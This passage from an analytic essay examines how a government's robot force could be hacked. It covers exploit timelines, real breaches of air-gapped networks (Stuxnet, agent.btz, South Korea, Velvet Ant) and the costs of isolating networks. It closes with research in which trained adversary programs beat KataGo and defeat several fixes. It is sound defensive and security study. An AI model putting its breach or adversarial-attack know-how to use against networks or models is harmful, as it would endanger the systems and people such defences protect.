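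AI may give attackers a head start even before the patch is out. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the OCaml programming language. Madhavapeddy knew only roughly what a flaw was about, but used AI agents to find it well before the public patch. This is one person's experience with open-source code, which anyone can search, so the danger may be smaller for a robot whose software is secret. But an adversary with a captured robot would know where to search if a remark leaked that engineers were looking at the robots' message routine.

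A government that patches its own fleet has an advantage over Microsoft because it can hide the repair inside a routine update. The repair stays secret only until an adversary captures an updated robot or intercepts the update.

Testing a patch on a few robots first can expose the flaw before the rest are fixed. If the government tries the patch on 100 robots for a week, an adversary who captures one of them has up to a week to attack the other 9,900. A faster rollout leaves less time, but if the number of unpatched robots halved every ten hours, as with Windows Update, about 20% of the force would still be vulnerable after a day. The government could also send every robot an encrypted patch and release the key once most of them had it, so that the patch revealed little until they were ready to install it. An adversary could still learn about the flaw from a captured test robot, because test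 robots have to run the patched software.

The adversary who found the flaw learns from the patch that the exploit will soon stop working. In the terms of Axelrod and Iliev's model, the exploit's persistence has dropped almost to zero, so the stakes no longer have to be high to justify using it. A slow rollout could therefore prompt the adversary to attack before every machine is patched.

### Minus seven days, 80 days and under 24 hours

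Time-to-exploit is the time from a patch's release to the first observed attack on the flaw. Published figures for the speed of attackers seem to contradict each other because they measure different intervals. Kutscher gives a mean time-to-exploit of minus seven days for 2025. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives a median of 80 days for the first half of 2026, and Microsoft gives a median of under 24 hours.

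| Figure | Starts | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Kutscher: mean of −7 days | Release of the patch | First known attack |
| Garrity: median of 80 days | Publication of the flaw's entry in the public CVE catalogue | First evidence of an attack |
| Microsoft: median under 24 hours | "Discovery in the wild" | Weaponisation |

Kutscher's number is negative because it includes zero-days, which attackers use before there is a patch. In 2023, the last year with a detailed breakdown, 97 of the 138 exploited flaws that Mandiant examined were zero-days, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. Attackers first used the other 41 after the patch, mostly within a month. The mean time from patch to first use that year was five days. It was 63 days in 2018, when the series began, and minus one in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off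 access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

A mean of minus seven days can combine attacks from well before and well after the patch, so attackers may not typically strike a week before it. If they exploit seven flaws 20 days before the patch and three others 10, 20 and 40 days after it, the mean is minus seven days, although no attack began seven days before the patch. More zero-days in the sample, or earlier ones, would lower the mean even if attackers took just as long as before to exploit flaws after a patch was released.

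About 23% of the 495 flaws in Garrity's sample had evidence of exploitation on or before the day of publication. But he selected flaws by when the first evidence of an attack appeared, whatever their age, so a flaw published in 2021 and first attacked in 2026 counts as a wait of five years. If nine old flaws with waits of more than a year are added to the ten in the example, and each patch came out on the day of publication, the median wait for all 19 is 40 days. The median rises because the sample now includes flaws that attackers ignored for a long time, even though attackers have not slowed down.

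Garrity's median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80, which suggests that attackers are getting faster. But in his data, about 200 flaws had known attacks within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, close to the comparable figures for 2024 and 2025. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) uses the publication date as a stand-in for when defenders find out about a flaw, though some will have heard earlier from the software's maker.

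The result can change greatly depending on which flaws are counted. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, measured the time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on CISA's list and found a median of 5.0 days, down from 8.5. VulnCheck's list is far broader. VulnCheck had seen attackers use 61 of Garrity's 495 flaws against its decoy machines, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. A third of the 495 were in software for managing websites, such as WordPress plugins, which many agencies and large companies may not use.

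Microsoft's figure ends at weaponisation, which normally means that somebody has a working exploit. An attack may come later or never. The starting point, "discovery in the wild", is vague and could mean the first sighting of either the flaw or someone using it. The same summary says that the time from disclosure to exploitation has shrunk to "single-digit days", which is a better number to compare with Garrity's and much closer to Rapid7's.

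Kutscher's figure shows that many attackers don't wait for a patch, so a government can't protect its robot force from them by installing patches quickly. Microsoft's figure is more useful for judging a second adversary, who might turn a captured patch into an exploit within a day or so if the software is familiar. An unusual robot's software would probably take longer. Garrity's 80 days shouldn't reassure the government much, because criminals who can choose among thousands of flaws have no reason to hurry over most of them, while an enemy state that had just learned how to disable the government's entire army would want to start at once.

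## How isolated networks have been breached

Fast patching doesn't protect a robot force from an attacker who strikes before a patch exists, so the force's owner might try to keep attackers out by air-gapping the command network. Spies have been getting malware across air gaps since about 2005. They have also spent years inside networks that the owners wrongly believed were unreachable from outside. Nearly all of these intruders wanted information, which makes it harder to judge what a saboteur could have done with the same access.

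### Seventeen frameworks for crossing air gaps

The Slovak security company ESET (2021) reviewed every publicly known air-gap "framework", a set of malicious programs that work together to get data into or out of an isolated network. It counted 17 over 15 years, including four that came to light in the first half of 2020. All 17 used USB drives to carry data, attacked Windows computers and did some spying. At least one, Stuxnet, could also damage machinery.

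In most of the frameworks, the attacker first infects an internet-connected computer by email or another ordinary method. When somebody plugs a USB drive into that computer, a malicious program copies itself onto the drive. The person later takes the drive to the isolated network, where the program collects files and hides them on the drive. The attacker receives the files once the drive is plugged back into the first computer. A few frameworks don't use an internet-connected computer. ESET thinks these need an agent on site to prepare the drive and start the program.

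About half of the frameworks can only carry information out, so the attacker can't send them new commands once they have crossed the gap. The others can receive commands, but most accept only a few, such as a command to steal certain files.

According to ESET, all the known users of malware frameworks for air-gapped systems were highly capable groups of the kind that usually work for states. SecurityWeek's *17 Malware Frameworks Target Air-Gapped Systems for Espionage* notes that researchers have tied some of the frameworks to particular state-backed groups with high confidence. An armed opposition that wanted to attack an isolated robot force might therefore need help from a foreign government or an insider.

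The finding that all 17 did some spying partly reflects how ESET chose them. ESET included malware only if it had a hidden way to communicate between the isolated computer and the attacker. It would not have counted a program that an agent carried in and that wrecked machines on a set date without ever reporting back. But breaches outside this definition, such as those through a network cable, have also mostly been for espionage, so the definition is probably not the whole explanation.

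The finding about Windows may reflect which offices spies want to enter more than how safe other systems are. Many robots run Linux, and the small number of known attacks on isolated Linux machines is no reason to think those machines are harder to breach.

### Carried in on a USB drive

In autumn 2008 a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another, spread through American military networks, including classified ones. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, disclosed the incident two years later, as The Washington Times (2010) reported. He said a foreign intelligence agency had put the worm on a flash drive that somebody plugged into a military laptop in the Middle East. In a speech recounted by CHDS, an American training centre for homeland security, Lynn said someone had been using a memory stick to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one. He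 said the defence department had not previously thought anyone could penetrate its classified networks.

Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, reports that cleaning out the worm agent.btz took nearly 14 months and that the military banned USB drives from November 2008 to February 2010. It is unclear how long the worm spread before anyone noticed. It was a variant of a three-year-old program that Symantec had rated a very low risk. Some of the people who removed it doubted that spies were responsible. They never established whether any information got out, and the classified networks had so few links to the internet that the worm would have had trouble sending any.

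The 2008 case is better evidence of how far a simple program can spread inside a closed network. One officer told Shachtman that the speed of the spread was frightening. General Kevin Chilton, whose command helped defend military networks, asked how many computers there were and could not get an answer in over a month. A government would probably know how many robots it had, but might not keep as careful a list of the laptops that mechanics plug into them.

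Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges undetected for 17 months, became public in 2010. It had crossed the air gap on USB drives, using a Windows flaw that let it start by itself. ESET, quoted by SecurityWeek, says the worm also collected information about projects in the Siemens software that engineers use to program industrial controllers.

Stuxnet proved that malware can cross an air gap and break machines on the other side. But its damage built up slowly, and an attacker who wants to help an invasion or an uprising needs the machines to fail soon and at the same time.

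Two later cases show whether the pattern ESET described in 2021 still holds. GoldenJackal is an espionage group that nobody has tied to a particular country. ESET found that the group used one set of tools at a South Asian embassy in Belarus in August and September 2019, and detected the group's tools there again in July 2021. From May 2022 to March 2024, GoldenJackal repeatedly attacked a government organisation in the European Union with a second, more flexible set. ESET calls it unusual for a group to build two such toolsets in five years.

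ESET recognised the 2019 attack only after it came across the newer tools in May 2022, nearly three years later. Although this is one of the best-documented cases, ESET doesn't know how GoldenJackal first got into either victim's computers. At the embassy, ESET saw parts of the toolset on computers connected to the internet, but it never saw the program that copied files from the isolated computers onto the drives, and inferred that there must have been one.

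*APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes the more recent case, a North Korean campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025. One of the attackers' tools carried commands and stolen data across the air gap on removable drives, and another spread the infection to new computers by replacing the files on a drive with disguised shortcuts. Other programs recorded keystrokes, sound and video. Park doesn't name an isolated network that the attackers reached, so the evidence shows what they were preparing to do more than what they achieved.

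Both groups used USB drives to spy on Windows computers, as the 17 earlier frameworks did. The method has lasted for two decades because people who work on isolated networks still need to move files in and out. A robot force would have the same need, because robots require maps, updates and new orders.

### A supplier and a forgotten cable

South Korea's military kept its internal network separate from the internet and had said that this made it safe. In December 2016 the defence ministry confirmed that hackers, presumably North Korean, had breached it and compromised classified material, according to Gamel (2016). The intruders seem to have entered in August and spread their malware by late September, so they were probably inside for weeks before anyone noticed.

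Military prosecutors found that the hackers first broke into the company that made the military's antivirus software, according to Choi's *Government Loses Lawsuit Against Domestic Companies*. The hackers studied the company's source code and digital certificates, then used what they had learned to enter the ministry's antivirus server on the internet side. From there they reached the internal network at a data centre where somebody had connected the two networks.

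A single computer plugged into both networks let the hackers in, Business Insider reports. Rhee Cheol-hee, a South Korean lawmaker, said the link was a connector that workers should have removed straight after maintenance. The malware infected 3,200 computers, 700 of them linked to the internal network, according to Arab Times.

Official accounts of the damage changed. In December 2016, Arab Times reported that military investigators believed nobody had stolen the information on the affected server. In October 2017, officials confirmed the theft of more than 200 gigabytes from the ministry's networks, including joint war plans with the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of South Korean government computers (2016)*.

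The ministry had relied on the networks being isolated without checking that they were. The government sued the antivirus supplier and the network contractor for five billion won. It argued that they had failed to keep the networks apart and had not reported the break-in at the supplier, even after the police told them about it. A Seoul court ruled against the government.

This breach is perhaps the most worrying of all the known ones for the owner of a robot force. Antivirus software runs on nearly every computer in an organisation and regularly receives new files from a central server, which the computers accept automatically. A robot force would have a similar server for its updates, and an intruder who controlled it could reach every robot through the updates meant to protect them.

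### Insiders

In most of the USB cases, the people who carried the drives didn't know they were helping an attacker. But some frameworks need someone on site to run the malicious program on purpose. ESET infers this from how these frameworks work, and hasn't identified the people who may have used them.

In November 2026 the head of the Indian Air Force, Ashutosh Dixit, warned of growing insider threats at a time when people are easier targets than hardware, according to the Free Press Journal's *‘Espionage, Not Honey Trap’* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms* (2026) connects the warning to India's air-gapped defence networks. The same month, webindia123's *Indian Air force espionage case* (2026) reported an allegation that a Pakistani intelligence operative had sent an Indian wing commander malware to install on phones and laptops. The allegation is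 so far unproven, and infecting a phone or laptop would not by itself breach an air-gapped network.

A foreign intelligence service would have far fewer people to recruit in an automated force than in an army. But a single bribed technician with access to the master copy of the robots' software could betray the whole force, far more than the one unit a soldier can usually betray. The government could reduce this risk by requiring two technicians to approve every change, but that wouldn't help if the adversary recruited both.

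### Networks that were only partly separate

In the longest known stay in an isolated network, the intruders went unnoticed for close to a decade. Mitchell (2026), in *Sygnia uncovers Velvet Ant breach dating back to 2016*, reports that a group with links to China, which the security company Sygnia calls Velvet Ant, broke into a large organisation whose critical infrastructure network had no direct connection to the internet. The earliest traces dated from 2016, and Sygnia published its investigation of Operation Highland in June 2026.

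The intruders started on internet-facing servers, moved through the organisation's other systems, and used a web server as a bridge to the isolated part, so they did not need a USB drive. There they replaced the programs that check logins on Linux machines with altered copies. As The Hacker News explains, some copies let the intruders in with a secret password, while others recorded real users' passwords. The intruders' activity looked like normal administration, and the isolation later slowed the cleanup.

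According to Help Net Security's *China-linked spies backdoored authentication stack to stay hidden for years*, Sygnia doesn't say how the group got into the first servers. The group may have used a zero-day or only a stolen password. Outsiders can't check Sygnia's account because it hasn't named the victim, and the company sells investigations, so it benefits from dramatic findings. Still, the account is detailed and fits the group's history of hiding in other equipment that defenders seldom inspect.

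The intruders reached the network over existing connections, so it was not air-gapped in the strict sense, although Muncaster (2026) calls it that in *AI Autopsy*. Jared Atkinson, the chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, told Muncaster that whether an attacker can eventually find a path to a system matters more than whether the system is directly connected to the internet. A network that looks sealed on its owner's diagram may still be reachable through a server that an administrator set up years ago for convenience.

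Another group with links to China reached isolated networks through virtualisation software, which lets one physical computer act as several. TechIntelPro's *Sygnia Uncovers Fire Ant* (2025) describes that campaign as espionage too. The campaign shows why separating networks with software alone is weak, since an attacker who controls the software may be able to cross between them.

The table compares the main breaches.

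| Breach | Isolation | Way in | Time undetected | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military, 2008 | Classified networks with very few links to the internet | USB drive | Unclear | Nearly 14 months of cleaning; no confirmed theft |
| Stuxnet, public in 2010 | Air-gapped | USB drive | 17 months | Damaged centrifuges |
| South Korean military, 2016 | Separate except for a forgotten link | Antivirus supplier, then the link | Probably weeks | Over 200 gigabytes stolen |
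| Embassy in Belarus, 2019 | Air-gapped | USB drive; first entry unknown | Nearly three years | Spying, extent unknown |
| EU government organisation, 2022–2024 | Unclear | Unknown; tools could cross air gaps | Unclear | Spying, extent unknown |
| Operation Highland, traces from 2016 | No direct internet access, but reachable through other systems | Internet-facing servers | Nearly ten years | Stolen passwords and sensitive data |

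Only the Iranian plant and the embassy clearly had strict air gaps, and in both cases the attackers needed people to carry their programs in. Operation Highland's intruders could get in over the network at any time, which is far more useful to someone who wants to strike at a particular moment. The owner of a robot force should therefore worry at least as much about connections it has forgotten or thinks are under control as about USB drives.

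### Sound, light and radio

Researchers have found many ways to get data out of an isolated computer without a drive or a cable. Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University in Israel is among the most prolific. In a slide presentation, Guri (2018) lists hidden channels that use sound, light, heat, magnetism and radio waves. A malicious program might make a computer give off a faint signal that a nearby receiver can pick up.

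This research assumes that the attacker already has a program inside the isolated network and needs a way to send information out. For a saboteur, the hard part is getting the program in, and it may not need to send anything back once it is there.

ESET found in 2021 that no publicly disclosed attack had used such signals. Some people had claimed real cases, but none had a published analysis that other experts had reviewed. The later breaches don't change this, since GoldenJackal and the North Korean group used USB drives and Operation Highland's intruders used network connections. Spies may have tried signals without anyone noticing, because a faint sound leaves less evidence than an infected drive. More likely, they have seldom needed to, though a government that banned every USB drive from its command network would give them more reason to try.

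Signals are a more practical threat to robots than to office computers. A patrol robot's cameras, microphones and radios take in information from its surroundings all day. A program already hidden in the robot could use them to receive a signal to act, without any of the laboratory methods.

### Breaches that nobody has counted

A government can't use these cases to estimate how likely its own isolated network is to be breached. That would require the number of breaches and the number of isolated networks at risk, and nobody knows either. Counting frameworks doesn't give the number of breaches, since attackers may use one framework against dozens of networks or never succeed with it.

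The known cases fit a low risk of breach and a much higher one equally well, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there were 1,000 isolated military networks over the 15 years that ESET examined, and spies breached 15 of them. The risk would be about 0.1% per network per year, or 1% over ten years. If those 15 were only the 5% of breaches that came to light, the true number would be 300, and the risk would be 2% per year, or about 18% over ten years. Even a correct average would be too low for the network that controlled a country's entire army, because foreign states would try much harder to get into it.

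Many successful breaches are probably missing. Security companies discover new malware largely through reports that their products send back from customers' computers, and an air-gapped computer can't send any, which ESET calls a significant blind spot. A sample of one framework, USBStealer, dates from 2005, but no researcher described the framework publicly until 2014. Three of the 17 frameworks are known only from Vault 7, a leak of documents about the CIA's hacking tools, and ESET has never found a copy of them in use. Other agencies probably have undetected frameworks too.

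SecurityWeek reports that most of the frameworks seemed to fall out of use soon after researchers exposed them. The attackers may have abandoned them, or the antivirus software on isolated computers may have been too out of date to detect them, in which case some of the spying may have continued.

Failed attempts are missing too. South Korea is one of the few countries to have published a count. Asia Economy's *Hackers Targeting Military Secrets... Majority from Chinese IP Addresses* reports that the country's military recorded 9,533 attempts from abroad to hack its defence information system in 2019, up from about 4,000 in 2017, and said that none had succeeded. This does not show that the chance of success is below one in 9,533, because some of the attempts may have been automated probes that no state cared about, and the military could count only those it noticed. In the summer of 2016,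 before it discovered that year's breach, the military would also have said that nobody had breached its internal network.

When separation works, it rarely gets much attention. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System* (2026) reported that hackers breached a US Air Force cloud system in November 2026 without affecting classified or mission-critical systems. Separation seems to have worked, although it is unclear whether the hackers tried to go further, and the investigation was still under way.

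### From spying to sabotage

No publicly known attack has crossed an air gap and stopped a large number of machines at a chosen hour. Attackers have managed parts of this separately. Agent.btz spread widely through classified networks, the intruders in the South Korean breach reached 700 computers through one link, and Stuxnet broke machinery. An attack on a robot army would have to combine wide reach, a harmful effect and precise timing.

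Timing is the hardest of these to achieve with a USB drive, because an order to attack can't arrive until somebody carries a drive across. If that happens once a week, the order could arrive up to a week late, and on different days for different machines. The attacker could set the date in advance, but would then have trouble calling off the attack if the invasion were delayed by a week. Intruders with a live connection, like those in Operation Highland, would not have this problem.

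The lack of known cases may have more to do with motive than with difficulty. Axelrod and Iliev's model implies that an intruder should not give up quiet access for a visible attack unless the stakes are unusually high. For a state at peace, years of stolen documents are usually worth more than a day of disruption, so a state able to sabotage an isolated network would mostly choose to keep spying on it. Operation Highland's intruders could probably have done serious harm. The people removing them worried that a single wrong file could lock administrators out of a machine. The intruders had already replaced those same files, so they could presumably have locked administrators out on purpose.

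Sabotage demands more knowledge than theft, because a spy can copy files without understanding them, while a saboteur has to know what will make a particular machine fail. Stuxnet collected information about Siemens projects of the kind a saboteur would want. Identical robots reduce this work, since an adversary can practise on a single captured one. The command network is harder to practise on, because a full rehearsal might alert the owner. Even a state with years of access might therefore not know whether its attack would stop fifty robots or fifty thousand.

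## What isolation does to attack and repair

An air gap around a command network delays both the adversary's attack and the owner's patch, but the delay tends to hurt the owner more. The adversary can usually spend months getting in, because nothing has yet alerted the owner. The owner has to get the patch in after the robots have stopped, when an invasion or a coup may already be under way.

### Attacks prepared in advance

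An intruder with a live connection to the command network can watch the robots, pick the moment to halt them, and halt them again if the owner restarts them. An intruder who got in through a USB drive or a bribed technician usually can't do any of that and has to rely on code placed in advance, which acts at a set time or when a set condition occurs.

An attack set for a fixed time suits an adversary who chooses the date. A state that decides in March to invade in June can try to have its code in every robot by May, and the main effect of isolation is then to require more preparation. Some political dates are also known in advance. An opposition that expects the ruler to steal an election knows when officials will count the votes.

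Most uprisings aren't scheduled in advance. Suppose the robots connect to their bases once a week, on different days. A police killing brings crowds onto the streets, and an adversary who already controls the computers at the bases orders the robots to halt. The order would reach about 29% of them in two days and all of them in a week. The government would notice the first failures and could keep the other robots away from the bases.

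Code can wait for a condition instead of a date, such as an order that the government gives the robots only in an emergency. But the adversary has to guess beforehand what signals a robot will receive in an emergency. A drill could also set the code off by mistake, and a single false alarm could reveal the flaw that every robot shares. If the risk of a false alarm is 2% a month, the chance of at least one in three years is 1 − 0.98^36, or 52%.

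The code may also disappear before it is used. A government that reinstalls a clean copy of the software at every base visit would erase it, even without knowing about the flaw that let it in. The adversary might not find out, because no reports come out of the network, so relying on the code for an invasion would be risky.

AI may make isolated networks easier to attack. Rob Hughes, RSA's head of information security, told Muncaster that AI could shorten a campaign like Operation Highland, in which spies stayed in an isolated network for nearly a decade, and reduce the skill it takes. A capable model hidden inside the network might also detect an uprising from the robots' orders and camera images, so the attacker wouldn't have to define exactly what counts as one. This is speculative, and a program that large would be hard to hide in a small robot.

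### Patches carried in by hand

The owner of an isolated force has to copy each patch onto a drive, check the drive for malware and carry it to every base. If deliveries go out every three months, a finished patch waits 45 days on average. The owner could send an emergency courier, but only for a flaw it knows about and considers urgent.

After an attack, mechanics might have to visit every stopped robot. At 50 robots a day, they would need 200 days to get through a force of 10,000. To finish in five days, the government would need 40 times as many mechanics.

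Armed forces seldom publish patching times for their classified networks. The closest measurements come from operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and power lines. *Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems* (2017) tracked more than 100,000 industrial devices and found that fewer than 30% moved to a patched version within 60 days of a flaw's disclosure. At a constant rate, that is a half-life of almost four months or longer. Verizon's recent data give a half-life of about 18 days, but for flaws that attackers were already using, which owners have more reason to fix. Owners of industrial equipment usually wait for a scheduled shutdown so that the patch doesn't interrupt production.

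Some operators never patch their devices. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025) found about 1,200 controllers of a single model that were still vulnerable to a flaw made public in January 2018. About half of the Siemens controllers it found were also unpatched. Some of the devices in the scans may be decoys that researchers run to study hackers.

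Both studies looked at equipment connected to the internet, whose owners could get updates far more easily than the owner of an isolated network. Much of the delay must therefore have other causes, such as the cost of downtime and the fear of breaking something that works. Isolation would lengthen the delay. But people who leave industrial controllers open to the internet are probably more careless than most, and a ruler who depended on robots to stay in power would try harder to keep them patched.

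A faulty patch is also harder to undo on an isolated robot. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* that American officials named patches to the Federal Aviation Administration's communications network as a likely reason aircraft were grounded in November 2026. The patches were a response to problems that AI had found. Engineers can often withdraw a bad patch from a connected network remotely, but someone would have to visit isolated robots again, so their owner has reason to test a patch for longer before the first visit.

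The software on isolated devices also gets older, which helps an intruder who does get in. Rodda and Mavroudis describe a "walled garden" approach, in which an organisation guards the edge of its network and does little to secure the devices inside. They consider this pragmatic, because modifying industrial equipment can be very expensive, but anyone who gets past the wall finds the devices defenceless. An attacker has to develop a zero-day to break into an up-to-date device, but if nobody has patched the robots for two years, any suitable flaw published in that time will do.

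An owner who can't patch may be able to use a workaround, such as switching off the vulnerable feature. Huff, Gandu and Novák (2025), in *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!*, examined CISA's list of exploited flaws and found that software makers had published a specific workaround for only 13% of them. For 198 of the flaws, they worked out 252 remedies of their own but had not yet tested them on real equipment. The most common remedy was to divide the network so that attackers can't reach the vulnerable machine. An isolated force is already cut off from outside networks, which is the most obvious way to do this. Its owner could also separate the robots of each city, but a national order would then take longer to reach them.

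### The Operation Highland cleanup

Administrators normally replace a damaged program by downloading a clean copy, along with any other software it needs. Mitchell reports that Sygnia's repair team couldn't do this for most of the affected systems in Operation Highland, because those systems had no internet access. The servers also ran several kinds and versions of Linux, so the team had to match the replacements to each one.

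The repair was risky because the administrators needed the altered login programs to do the work. Help Net Security reports that in critical infrastructure, a mistake that locked them out could cause an outage. The team built a lab to rehearse the replacement and prepared ways to reverse it. The team also recorded every server's setup beforehand and tested the logins immediately afterwards.

The order of the steps also mattered. New passwords don't help while the altered programs remain, because those programs can record them too (The Hacker News, 2026). The intruders had also added their own keys to some servers' lists of trusted users, which let them in without a password. If the team had replaced the altered programs but missed the keys, the intruders could have come back.

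Patching would not have removed these intruders, because they had changed trusted programs after getting in. The Hacker News recommends comparing the programs on each machine with known-good copies. In a connected force, a central computer could start this check on every robot at once, although a compromised robot might send back a false result. If the robots are isolated, someone has to go to each one or wait for it to come in.

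Identical robots would be easier to clean than the mixture of servers in Sygnia's case. Engineers could prepare one replacement, practice installing it on one robot, and then install it on the rest. But identical robots would also be less work for intruders. The intruders in Operation Highland made nine versions of a single login component, but one might be enough for an army of identical robots.

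Chen Tiktin, who leads an incident response team at Sygnia, told Muncaster that organisations should regularly make offline copies of critical networks and test that they can deploy them immediately. A robot force could likewise store a tested copy of its software at every base, with the tools to install it. This would save the time needed to bring in clean software from outside, though engineers would still have to remove the flaw that the attacker used.

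### Isolation and central command

A robot force can't be useful if it is completely isolated. The robots need orders, up-to-date maps and perhaps photos of people they are supposed to arrest. They occasionally need new software or a retrained AI model, and mechanics have to plug in equipment to find faults. An attacker can use any of these as a way in. Even a map file can carry an attack if the program that reads it has a flaw.

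The table compares a force that takes orders by radio, one that acts alone between visits to base, and one that never joins a network and gets everything on physical media such as USB drives.

| Force | When an attacker's order can arrive | When a patch can arrive | What the ruler gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanded by radio | At any moment, for robots in contact | Within hours, if the robots still accept it | Little, as long as the radio works |
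| Alone between visits to base | At the next visit | At the next visit | The power to redirect or recall robots on patrol |
| Updated only by physical media | When someone brings an infected drive | When someone brings a clean drive | Quick orders, and current knowledge of what the robots are doing |

A force commanded by radio is exposed even if the government encrypts its orders, because a robot has to process at least part of each message before it can tell whether the message is genuine. If the flaw is in that step, anyone with a suitable transmitter may be able to reach it without stealing a key or entering the command network.

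Robots that act alone avoid this, but they can't respond to changes of plan. A ruler who sends them out on Monday to clear a square can't call them off on Tuesday after reaching a deal with the protesters. If they visit base once a week, their orders are three and a half days old on average. An uprising can change completely in that time, so for many rulers this loss of control would be more dangerous than hackers.

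A force that relies on drives needs many technicians to carry them, so a ruler who bought robots to avoid depending on soldiers would depend on these technicians instead. Any of them might bring in malware, knowingly or not. Any of them might also refuse to deliver an order to shoot, which would restore some of the human restraint that automation removes.

As a compromise, a government could install software from drives and use the radio only for a few fixed commands, such as "stop" and "return to base". Programmers could keep the routine that reads these commands very short and prove that it has no memory errors. But an adversary could halt the force just by forging the stop command. Leaving that command out would also be dangerous, because the government would have no quick way to halt commandeered robots. Most rulers would probably keep full radio control and accept the risk, since robots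 that nobody can redirect are of limited use against a moving crowd.

### The US Air Force cloud breach

In November 2026 news organisations reported that hackers had breached Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud computing platform. One of five anonymous sources in the Straits Times' *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026) said the hackers had used a software vulnerability to reach the control plane, the part of a cloud system that manages the rest, and compared it to a universal remote. According to the Associated Press, the hackers got in early in 2026 but did not affect any classified or mission-critical systems. If so, separation protected the most important systems even though the hackers had reached a powerful central one.

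This account is very preliminary. The reassuring part comes from one anonymous person, who called the breach a minor nuisance, while a source in The Straits Times called it a big deal. The military says publicly that its systems are secure, according to AFP's *US military says cyber systems secure after reports of Air Force hack* (2026). Bernstein's *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (2026) reported on 3 December that the defence department had still not confirmed the attack. Scripps News' *Air Force cloud breach may have exposed sensitive military information* (2026) raises the possibility of a serious leak, which could have happened even if nothing classified got out. The Straits Times could not establish who the hackers were, how far they got or whether they stole anything.

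Bernstein describes the Air Force's Cloud One as a "zero trust" system, a term that generally means checking every request, even one from inside the network. The hackers reportedly reached the control plane anyway. A government that secured each robot this way would still have reason to keep the command network separate.

Contractors reportedly found the intrusion while patching or upgrading the platform. If the hackers got in early in the year and the contractors found them in the autumn, as The Straits Times suggests, they had been inside for more than six months. Maintenance gives engineers a reason to look closely at a system, so an isolated force that updates its software once a year would have fewer chances to find an intruder by accident.

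The discovery also disrupted repairs. The Straits Times reports that the Air Force's staff could no longer update the applications running on Cloud One, just as software makers were disclosing a new batch of serious vulnerabilities. The platform has about 1,300 customers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD Canceled the Air Force’s $1.4B ‘Cloud One’ Contract*. A government that commands its robots by radio could face the same problem. If intruders reached the server that sends out patches, the government would have to stop using it, and every robot would keep its known flaws until the server was safe again. A government that normally patches by radio would therefore do well to keep enough drives and trained mechanics to patch the robots by hand.

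## Flaws in trained models and why they are harder to fix

Mechanics can carry a patch to an isolated robot on a drive, but someone has to write the patch first. A robot might use a trained AI model to tell a rifle from an umbrella or to understand spoken orders. If the flaw is in that model, there may be nothing to patch in the usual sense.

### No faulty line to remove

A programmer who finds the mistake in the example robots' message routine can add the missing check and perhaps prove that the mistake is gone.

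A neural network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts over many examples until the network usually gives the right answer. If the network takes an umbrella for a rifle in a certain light, engineers can't point to a wrong weight, and the weights involved probably also help it recognise many other things. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, note that there is still no consensus on why changes too small for a person to notice can fool a network.

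The owner can retrain the network on examples of the mistake, filter out suspicious inputs, or add a second system that can overrule the first. Any of these may cause new errors. For example, a robot retrained on thousands of umbrellas might start to miss real rifles. Ordinary patches break things too, but a programmer can see which lines changed and so has a better idea of what to test.

### Strong Go programs and weak opponents

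The clearest test of such repairs comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, a free program that plays far better than any human. They trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query how the copy would play in any position, but it had no access to the copy's weights and could make only legal moves.

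The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games, though only when KataGo played without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a fixed rule against passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

They trained another adversary against the version with the rule, and it learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which the adversary then captured. It won 97% of games against the ordinary KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. At ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a high-end home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. KataGo typically rated its chance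 of winning above 99% until just before it lost the ring, so an owner might not be able to detect an attack on a robot from the robot's confidence in its own judgement.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original adversary won none of its 50 games against a version from May 2023. After further training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against the same version, using a slightly different ring.

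*Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, contrasts the ring with the passing trick, which the researchers could patch by hand. A rule about passing is easy to state, and a Go program can check it exactly because it has the exact position of every stone. A robot can rarely check a rule that way. "Never fire at someone with raised hands" is also easy to state, but the robot has to rely on its vision model to detect the hands.

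### Three defences against the ring

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. The first was the developers' own method of practising on ring positions, which they had continued and expanded. The second was nine rounds of training, in each of which an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo then trained against it. For the third, Tseng and colleagues built a new Go program using a transformer, a different type of network, in case the old type caused the weakness.

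| Defence | Positions examined per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% (a new trick without a ring) |
| The same, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same | 65,536 | 42% (a different adversary) |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

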